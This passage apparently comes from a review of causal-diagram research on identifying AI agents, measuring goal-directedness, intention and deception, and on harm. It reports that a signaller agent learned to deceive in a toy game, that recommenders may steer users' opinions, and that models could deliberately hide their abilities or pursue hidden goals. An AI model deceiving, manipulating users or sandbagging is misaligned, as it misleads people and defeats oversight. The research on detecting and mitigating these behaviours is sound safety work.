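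The same algorithm then identifies which arrows between mechanisms are terminal edges, meaning those that lead from something an agent cares about for its own sake. An arrow $\tilde{W} \to \tilde{V}$ is terminal if it passes two tests. First, $\tilde{V}$ must still respond to $\tilde{W}$ when the algorithm removes W's effects on all other variables, which shows that W matters in itself and not just as a means to something else. Second, $\tilde{V}$ must stop responding when the algorithm removes V's effects on other variables, which shows that V was being chosen for its effects.

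The experimenter could cut the link from position to cheese by giving the mouse cheese at random, wherever it ends up. The mouse would then have no reason to care about the ice. The experimenter could also cut the link from the mouse's move to its position by carrying it to a random square whatever it does. The mouse would then have no reason to adapt to anything.

| Arrow | After cutting the first variable's effects | After cutting the effects of the mouse's move | Terminal? |
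|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese location → policy | Remains, as getting cheese has no further effects in the model | Disappears | Yes |
| Slipperiness → policy | Disappears | Disappears | No |

The second algorithm converts these results into an influence diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. Here the only terminal edge runs from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$, so the mouse's move is the decision and getting the cheese is the utility. The mouse's position is an ordinary variable, which matters only as a way of getting cheese. In larger systems, the algorithm groups the decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect, and assigns each group to one agent.

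### What the method assumes

*Discovering Agents* proves that the two algorithms together produce the correct diagram for any system that meets five assumptions. To show that they find every decision, the proof takes a path from a decision to one of the agent's utilities and sets the mechanisms so that each variable on the path copies the one before it. The agent then does best by choosing 1. If the experimenter reverses the function that determines the utility, the agent does best by choosing 0, and this change of policy reveals a terminal edge. The proof also shows that the algorithms don't mistake other variables for utilities. After the first cut, a variable that isn't a utility has no effects on other variables, so it can't affect an agent's success and no agent responds to its mechanism.

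The assumptions, in plain words, are as follows.

1. Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and no two agents share a utility. If a person and a robot assistant have the same utility, the algorithm treats them as a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose choices affect its utility only because another agent adapts to its policy.
2. Every agent chooses the best policy in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes. A mouse that didn't learn that the cheese had moved would keep going right, and the algorithm would classify it with the rock.
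3. An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one. Suppose the mouse switched direction for no reason when its move made no difference. It would seem to be responding even after the second cut, so the algorithm would reject the terminal edge and miss the decision.
4. Only decisions adapt in order to achieve something. Suppose a keeper wanted the mouse to get the cheese and gritted the ice depending on where the cheese was. The algorithm would label the mouse's position as a decision.
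5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. If q could only vary between 0.6 and 0.9, the mouse's best move would never depend on it, and the algorithm would miss the link between the cheese and the policy.

The paper treats the first assumption as the most restrictive. For trained AI systems, the second seems at least as serious, because a system that does well in training may respond badly to a change it never encountered there. The paper also gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't require perfect agents. The algorithm will find a decision if the model includes the agent's utility, or a variable through which the decision affects that utility, and the experimenter can change that variable's mechanism in ways that alter the agent's policy, though it may also report decisions that don't exist.

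### Correcting two diagrams

In the actor-critic learner, the first algorithm finds that the critic's policy responds to $\tilde{S}$, the way actions change the state, because accurate reward predictions depend on what actions do. The actor's policy doesn't respond to $\tilde{S}$ as long as the critic's policy stays the same, because the actor follows the critic's estimates. One terminal edge runs from $\tilde{Y}$ to the actor's policy and another from $\tilde{W}$ to the critic's. The second algorithm therefore finds two agents, an actor that tries to choose highly rated actions and a critic that tries to rate them accurately.

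The diagram in Christiano's example was wrong because it treated the actor's decision as an ordinary variable. Correcting this doesn't immediately give the right incentives, because the criteria from *Agent Incentives* apply only to diagrams with one agent. The researchers say that criteria for several agents would have to capture the combined influence of the actor and critic, and they don't provide any. But they point out that an assessor can leave out the critic and draw the chain A → S → R, with reward as the utility. This diagram is less detailed but accurate, and it shows an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward.

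The paper also found a problem with one of the group's own proposals, a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Its diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on users' opinions. But if engineers build the click predictor from past data about users, a change in how posts affect opinions would change the data, and therefore the predictions and the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph then contains a path from the way opinions change, through the way the system predicts clicks, to the policy. The recommender could therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though the ordinary diagram suggests that it has no incentive to.

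*Discovering Agents* acknowledges that this casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis and on several papers that use it. It proposes trusting the analysis only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. An assessor can check this before applying the criteria by asking whether anything in the system other than its decisions would have turned out differently if the world worked differently. Anything that engineers fit to data could fail this check, including reward models and predictors of user behavior.

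### Frozen policies and language models

A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

The same is true of most reinforcement learning systems. After training, the policy is frozen and can't adapt to a change in what its actions do. Training in the changed world would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, but the policy generally doesn't. The paper argues that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and that people looking for goal-directed behaviour should often include this process.

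This makes sense for incentive analysis, which is about what policy training will produce. It is less helpful for judging how dangerous a finished system is. A chess program with a frozen policy wouldn't adapt if the rules changed, but it can still beat almost anyone at ordinary chess. A frozen policy could be just as effective at some harmful task, as long as the world stays similar to the one it trained in.

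Carey raised some harder cases in a comment under the forum post about *Discovering Agents*, such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved under different conditions. He therefore attributed the reflex to a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He distinguished such cases from what he called "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them. Humans are proper agents. Everitt thought an ant probably isn't quite one, but he described his ideas as half-developed.

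Language models are difficult to classify because their weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, but their behaviour can change a great deal in response to what they read. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, occurring over different timescales, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, part of the group's blog sequence. They use Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last group, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt.

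Suppose a language model plays the mouse in a text game and receives a message that the cheese is now usually on the left. If the model starts going left, whether its policy has changed depends on how the message is treated. If the message is an observation like any other input, the model has a single fixed policy that turns text into moves, and it hasn't adapted. If the message is instead a way of making the model aware of a change to $\tilde{U}$, and its policy is defined as the way it moves for the rest of the game, then the model has adapted, and the fixed weights together with the conversation form an agent.

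The second interpretation seems better because it matches how the paper treats people. The paper classifies humans as agents because they would usually change their behaviour if told that their actions now had different consequences, and it notes that telling them is easy in ordinary language. An assessor testing a language model this way should still make both cuts. A model might go left only because the message mentions the left, so the assessor should also say that moves no longer affect where the mouse ends up, and check that the model stops responding to news about the cheese. A model may well pass this test for some changes and fail it for others, which is a reason to measure agency by degrees.

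### Where the variables come from

Carey, one of the group's two founders, objected mainly that the algorithms require someone to have already divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. He thought that the definition worked well once this was done, but that physical systems don't come with such a division and there might be no right way to make it. He also thought that the paper made the concepts clearer, but that it did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

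Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division, but argued that the division arises naturally when a situation repeats. An appendix to the paper describes a program that repeatedly chooses an option X and receives a reward U. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. If the modeller removes the first round's choice and reward from the graph, an arrow remains from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's policy. Merging the two rounds then gives a graph with a terminal edge from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{X}$, and the algorithm correctly identifies the choice as a decision and the reward as a utility. The modeller only has to know which variables recur in each round.

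Roman Leventov wrote a critical reply to the *Discovering Agents* post, arguing that there is no clear boundary between mechanisms and ordinary variables. For instance, the group's diagrams show the recommender's model of a user's opinions as an ordinary variable, but Leventov thought it was clearly a mechanism. The paper acknowledges that earlier work by the group caused confusion by drawing a policy as though it were an ordinary variable. Leventov also objected to the assumption that policies stay fixed within a round. People can change their policy after a single event, and others can plan for this. The objection also applies to language models, since they may learn something mid-task that changes how they do the rest of it.

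Even when the division is clear, the results depend on which variables the modeller includes. In another example from the paper, a designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out the readings instead.

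The paper acknowledges that the labels depend on the choice of variables. Each label is reasonable, since people do talk about deciding on a blueprint and about deciding what kind of thermometer to produce. Kenton expected this choice to affect how many agents the method finds, but usually not whether it finds any. He had no results to confirm this.

A researcher who writes under the name Dalcy asked a more basic question in *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* (2024). A complete record of an actor-critic learner's training would be an enormous network of small calculations, with no labels such as "state" or "critic". To intervene on one of these high-level variables, someone would have to know which of the system's weights to change, and how.

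Dalcy's answer comes from a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, which uses cholesterol as an example. Studies that changed people's total cholesterol through their diet had inconsistent results, because the total combines two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on heart disease. Total cholesterol is therefore a bad variable for this purpose, since the effect of setting it to some level depends on how one does it. In general, let τ be a rule that summarises the states of a detailed model, and let ω be a rule that translates each detailed intervention i into a high-level one. The high-level variables are acceptable if

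$$\tau\big(P_{\text{detailed}}^{\,do(i)}\big) = P_{\text{high-level}}^{\,do(\omega(i))}$$

for every allowed intervention i. In other words, intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the outcome has to give the same result as intervening directly on the high-level model. Each high-level intervention must also correspond to at least one that someone could actually carry out.

Under this condition, a high-level model can contain loops even if the detailed one doesn't, for example when the high-level variables describe where a process eventually settles. This helps explain how loops between policies in a causal game could arise from a physical process in which causes always come before their effects.

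A modeller can use the condition to check whether a proposed set of variables is good, but not to find one. Dalcy set aside the problem of finding good variables efficiently. One commenter, who had worked on the problem with one of Rubenstein's co-authors, considered it a main reason Pearl's framework would probably not be a good basis for a theory of agency. Another replied that any theory that uses counterfactuals has the same difficulty, because there are always many ways something could have been different.

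It is unclear whether anyone had run the algorithms on a real system by 2026. The researchers worked out the paper's examples by reasoning about systems whose structure they already knew. Running the experiments would be slow. Kenton estimated that the time required grows with the square of the number of variables, which is roughly the number of pairs to check. But for each pair, the basic algorithm may also have to try every combination of settings for the other variables. If the policy comes from training, each new setting of a mechanism could require training the system again.

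Everitt wrote in the forum discussion that it wasn't possible to run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, "at least not yet". He valued the experiment mainly because someone could run it in principle, which makes claims about agency more precise. The journal version is also more cautious than the preprint. According to its abstract, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm discovers the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

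The experiments would be most practical in software simulations, where changing a mechanism is easy. Elsewhere, an assessor can use them as thought experiments, as the researchers did with the recommender, and ask whether each component would have turned out differently if its effects had been different.

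## Measuring goals, intentions and deception from behaviour

Suppose the mouse can see which side the cheese is on and runs towards it. Whether the algorithms from *Discovering Agents* identify the mouse as an agent depends on how someone labels the graph. If the cheese's position is a mechanism variable, the mouse's policy responds to it and the mouse counts as an agent. If the position is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, the algorithms find no agent, although the causes and effects are the same. Partly for this reason, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They also wanted a measure that researchers could compute, and a score fitted Dennett's view better, since goals can be more or less useful for predicting what a system does.

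### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how well a system's choices can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function with some level of competence. The score is how much more accurate these predictions are than those made by assuming that the system chooses at random.

The second prediction has to allow for imperfect agents. For each level of expected utility the system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

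$$P_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

When β is zero, all choices are equally likely. As β grows, the best choice becomes more likely and costly mistakes become much rarer than cheap ones. If there are n options, the score of a policy π is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log P_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

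Take a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is log 2, at which the formula also predicts 80%. The score is then

$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 - \log 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. The researchers suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases.

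Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because β halves to compensate. A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, so comparing scores from tasks of different sizes makes little sense.

For a sequence of decisions, an algorithm finds β by repeated adjustment. It calculates the utility the predicted policy would achieve, then raises β if the real system achieves more and lowers it if the real system achieves less. If the goal is unknown, the algorithm can search over utility functions at the same time. For example, someone who suspects that a recommender is steering its users' opinions, but doesn't know in which direction, could search over every utility function that depends on those opinions.

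MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and scored an optimal policy at each size.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Best score found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
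| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The search score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search score is lower than the true reward's, probably because the search, which guarantees only a lower bound, missed the best candidate.

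In another experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. With 10% random actions, the score for the true reward was 2.4, which is very low for an agent that otherwise acted optimally. This is probably because the formula gives a low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while the random actions were as likely to be steps towards the cliff as in any other direction. A system that pursues a goal most of the time can therefore get a low score if it makes mistakes that the formula treats as unlikely.

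The score also depends on which variables the assessor considers. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless. If the assessor leaves out the variable the system is optimising, the score will be misleadingly low. Computing the score requires trying out policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical outside small simulations.

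### Which outcomes an agent intends

Even a reliable score for a recommender wouldn't distinguish the effects it aims for from its side effects. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention to make this distinction. An agent intends an outcome if it would have done just as well by taking some other action, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

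In symbols, an agent with policy π intends the outcome of Y if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The right-hand side is the utility of the alternative when Y keeps the value it has under π. In the recommender example, the political post has a 0.7 chance of a click. If the apolitical post also left the user polarised, its chance would be 0.8, so the recommender intends to polarise the user. In the version where polarisation adds only 0.05 and the recommender shows the apolitical post, it does not intend to influence the user's opinions, even though it has an instrumental control incentive on them. Intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion.

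An agent may need several reasons to act. A donor might give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, but not for any one of these reasons alone. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative as good. It also applies to particular circumstances. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the recommender gets viewing time but doesn't intend it, because it would have got that time whatever it showed.

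Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects that someone was almost certain to cause. A person who blows up a plane for the insurance money doesn't intend the passengers' deaths under Ward and colleagues' definition, so an assessor worried about harmful side effects would need another concept.

Intention depends on the agent's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, in which the assessor guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policies only to gain utility. One direction of the proof follows because guaranteeing what π already produces doesn't affect π's utility. An optimal agent would then switch only to a policy that does at least as well under the guarantee, as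 the inequality requires.

They applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. It still ran to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so the coin alone wasn't its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route, so it did intend to get the coin.

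They also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that some outcome was guaranteed. They reported individual conversations but no success rates, so the results are only illustrations.

- A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help.
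- GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana", and gave hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.
- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused.

Taken literally, the third result implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user named it, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. This problem could affect any test that changes a prompt. The assessor could use several wordings, including some that mention the outcome without guaranteeing it, as the apple did.

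### Deception

Ward, Everitt and two colleagues had already used intention to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if it meets three conditions:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes the proposition, and it is false.
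- S doesn't believe it.

Belief also has a behavioural definition. T believes a proposition if T acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

In their main example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. An opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller, but can see only whether the signaller defends or retreats. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, and 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat.

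A weak signaller therefore gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. It would get 3 by retreating if the opponent were certain not to attack, so it defends to prevent an attack. The opponent acts as though it had seen a strong signaller, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The opponent thus has a false belief that the signaller doesn't share, so this is deception.

In this form, the definition doesn't require S to have caused the false belief. Suppose a shopkeeper cuts the price of an umbrella, and a customer buys it partly because they wrongly expect rain. The shopkeeper intended the sale and knows the forecast is dry, so all three conditions hold, even though the shopkeeper said nothing about the weather. This is different from lying about the forecast, though some people would call it deception by silence.

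Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of preventing deception in small games. The first uses the path-specific objective described earlier to train the signaller as if it couldn't influence the opponent. The second, shielding, checks each new policy for deception and keeps the last safe one if the new policy fails. In the signalling game, an unrestricted agent learned to deceive, while both methods produced the best honest policy.

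In a second game, the signaller had to tell its partner a hidden number to earn anything, but could occasionally earn more by lying about it. The path-specific objective removed all influence, honest or not, so the agent learned nothing. Shielding again found the best honest policy, but it needed a safe policy to start from and had to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games.

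### Whether language models use their abilities

MEG has another drawback for comparing AI systems. A system that tries hard but lacks the skill to reach a goal will look less goal-directed than a skilled system that makes little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has:

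$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

A score of 0 means that the model did no better than chance, and 1 means that it did as well as its abilities allow, so a model with poor abilities can still score 1. For instance, if random choices would produce a tower 15 cm tall, and the model could build one of 18 cm but builds one of 17 cm, its score is 2/3.

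Finding out what a model could have done is difficult, so the researchers used toy-block tasks that break down into simpler subtasks and tested each subtask separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower, using noisy measurements | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
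| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The same, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and measurements were typically off by 10% of the height. The model could take any number of measurements. In the building tasks, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appeared 20% of the time.

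For information gathering, the researchers first recorded the errors a model made in a subtask where it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the real task by adding a randomly chosen error of this kind to each block's height, picking the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recording their true combined height. The average over 10,000 simulations estimated what the model could have achieved by measuring as carefully as it did in the subtask. The other tasks used longer versions of the same procedure.

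The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. They left out models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the environment's replies. All eight models are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

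Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls on information gathering and the combined task that were too small to be sure of. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

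Goal-directedness also differed from task performance. None of the models completed the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness scores because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their scores were lower.

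The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With some exceptions among the Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers counted measurements in the height subtask or tested whether a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling. Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered information better when told to "really go for it", though still not as well as its abilities allowed, and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

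Conversation length didn't fully explain why the Gemini models did worse on the whole task. When the researchers led them through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, the models usually still did better than on the whole task.

The remaining gap may not reflect a lack of motivation. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may have trained the models to be brief, in which case the models were balancing the task against another goal. The method also relies on models doing their best on the subtasks. A model that was equally careless on the subtasks and the full task would seem fully goal-directed, and so would one that deliberately hid its abilities on both. The test measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so it couldn't identify a hidden goal, which would be a greater safety concern.

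### What an observer can't predict

Someone assessing a system mostly wants to know what it will do in untested situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much its past behaviour can establish about this. Their assumptions favour the observer, who sees the system's decisions, what it knew and how much utility resulted. They also assume that the system maximises expected utility according to its own world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

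An observer tries to predict what a system will do after some change, such as an intervention that fixes a variable Z at the value z. The system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels and affects whether treatment works. The AI will now treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level z. In the original data, 40% of patients were at this level. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so they contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment 1's overall advantage in success rate. Nobody has observed how the other 60% would respond at level z. Treatment 1 might work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, or the reverse, so the AI could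 believe that treatment 1's overall advantage is anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

The observer therefore can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit the original data perfectly and recommend opposite treatments for the new patients. In a case like this, where the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if

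$$P_1(Y=1, z) - P_0(Y=1, z) \;>\; 1 - P(z)$$

Here Y = 1 means the treatment works, and the subscripts show which treatment the patient received. The left-hand side is treatment 1's lead among patients already at level z, and the right-hand side is the share of patients who were not at that level. If 80% had been at level z and the treatments had worked as well for them as before, the lead would be 0.4 and the unknown share 0.2, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

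The bounds are loose because the data leave the world model partly unknown. No analysis of the same data could tighten them, because whenever the condition fails, two models fit the data but give different predictions. If the observer knows that something about a variable has changed but not how, past behaviour gives no information about which decision the system will prefer.

Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. In the paper's example, the lower bound falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the AI's beliefs can differ slightly from the true probabilities, and to −0.64 if the AI is pursuing something that usually, but not always, accompanies successful treatment. It is even harder to infer whether the system considers its decisions fair, because under the counterfactual definition of fairness, any behaviour is consistent with a system that believes it is being perfectly fair.

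Watching the system in several environments narrows the bounds, and knowing part of the causal structure can narrow them too. This is a reason to run tests that deliberately change the environment, like the one for intention, as well as watching the system do its normal work. Another option is to study the system's world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent's policy encodes a world model, though the proof doesn't establish how the agent uses it.

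### Whether goals depend on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or something to eat, now or later. Each description could predict its behaviour equally well. On their view, a goal-directedness score measures how well a particular formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

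Some of their counterexamples to MEG are unconvincing. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where no strategy beats wandering at random, and argue that the mouse would count as pursuing cheese. But the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, so its MEG score is zero, which seems right. They acknowledge that MEG may already cover a similar case with a stone in place of the mouse.

The point about rival descriptions is stronger, and the grid experiment supports it. The agent trained on a four-square goal scored 18.9 when measured against its true reward and 35.4 against a utility function found by the search. MacDermott and colleagues accept that scores depend on the choice of variables, and describe MEG as measuring the evidence those variables provide.

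However, many rival descriptions predict different behaviour in some situations. If a mouse might be looking for cheese or for anything yellow, an experimenter can put a yellow ball on one side and white cheese on the other. Before this experiment, the observer is uncertain because of a lack of data, which is the kind of uncertainty Bellot and colleagues analyse. The observer's choice of description matters more when two descriptions agree in every situation anyone cares about, but then a safety assessor has little reason to choose between them.

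Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that multi-agent settings make the calculations intractable. If two mice compete for cheese, each one's best move depends on its guess about the other's, and the number of possible strategies grows exponentially. This is a serious practical limit because many AI systems now interact with people and each other. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations, but accept that goal-directedness measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

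### Looking inside the model

Another response is to examine a system's internal workings, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this would reveal its goals either. Different systems may pursue the same goal in different ways, and a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance.

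In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success by reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with publicly available weights, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text.

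The researchers first tested the model's behaviour. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts. When there were two equally short routes and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In the 2025 evaluation by Everitt and colleagues, a detour to collect a useless key would count only as poor pursuit of the stated goal, though it may be a sign of a second goal.

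They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and its estimates of where the model and the goal were located were off by less than two squares on average. The researchers could then compare this rough picture of the model's "beliefs" with its moves.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the reconstructed map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The block tasks were designed to make the same distinction between ability and effort, but they depend on the model doing its best in a separate test, which this method doesn't require.

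The evidence is suggestive at best. About 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the reconstructed map matched the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real one did. With only four possible moves, some mistakes would also look optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The researchers improved the agreement by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

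The probes could also partly predict the model's plans. A probe predicted the model's next move 66% of the time after the model had written out its reasoning, compared with 42% beforehand. Over the same period, the accuracy of reading the map fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model needed less spatial detail once it had chosen a move.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing them in a single layer where a probe could read the map had no effect, so the researchers haven't yet established that the information the probes found guides the model's moves. The prompt also included the goal's location, and finding a goal that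 nobody had given the model would be much harder.

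## Recovering an agent's model of the world from its choices

Every method described so far requires someone to draw a causal diagram. The people assessing a system that acts in many different settings may not know enough to draw one, but the system may have learned enough. If an agent can perform well only by learning what causes what in its surroundings, its choices should reflect those causal relationships, and an assessor might be able to infer the diagram from those choices. Two theorems from the group, published in 2024 and 2025, give conditions under which this is possible.

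### Harm and counterfactual knowledge

Before either theorem, Richens had argued that AI systems need causal knowledge to avoid harming people. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a hypothetical disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Although 80% of patients survive with either treatment, doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of patients.

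The paper defines the harm of an action a by comparing it with a default action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment:

$$\text{expected harm} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U_{\bar a} - U_a\}\big]$$

Here $U_a$ and $U_{\bar a}$ are the utilities the same person would get under each action. Swapping them gives the expected benefit, and benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility. With survival worth 1, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. A system that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. A harm-averse system would subtract some multiple of the harm and choose treatment 1.

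A designer might try to get the same result more simply by giving the system a larger penalty for deaths after treatment 2, but this works only until conditions change. Suppose the treatments swap mechanisms, so that treatment 1 now kills 20% of patients and treatment 2 is harmless. Survival rates stay the same, so the system still picks treatment 1, even though it is now the harmful one. Richens and colleagues prove that for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, there is some change in conditions after which the system will cause needless harm, even if it retrains. The proof assumes only that people care about outcomes as well as which action the system takes. It doesn't show how often such changes happen.

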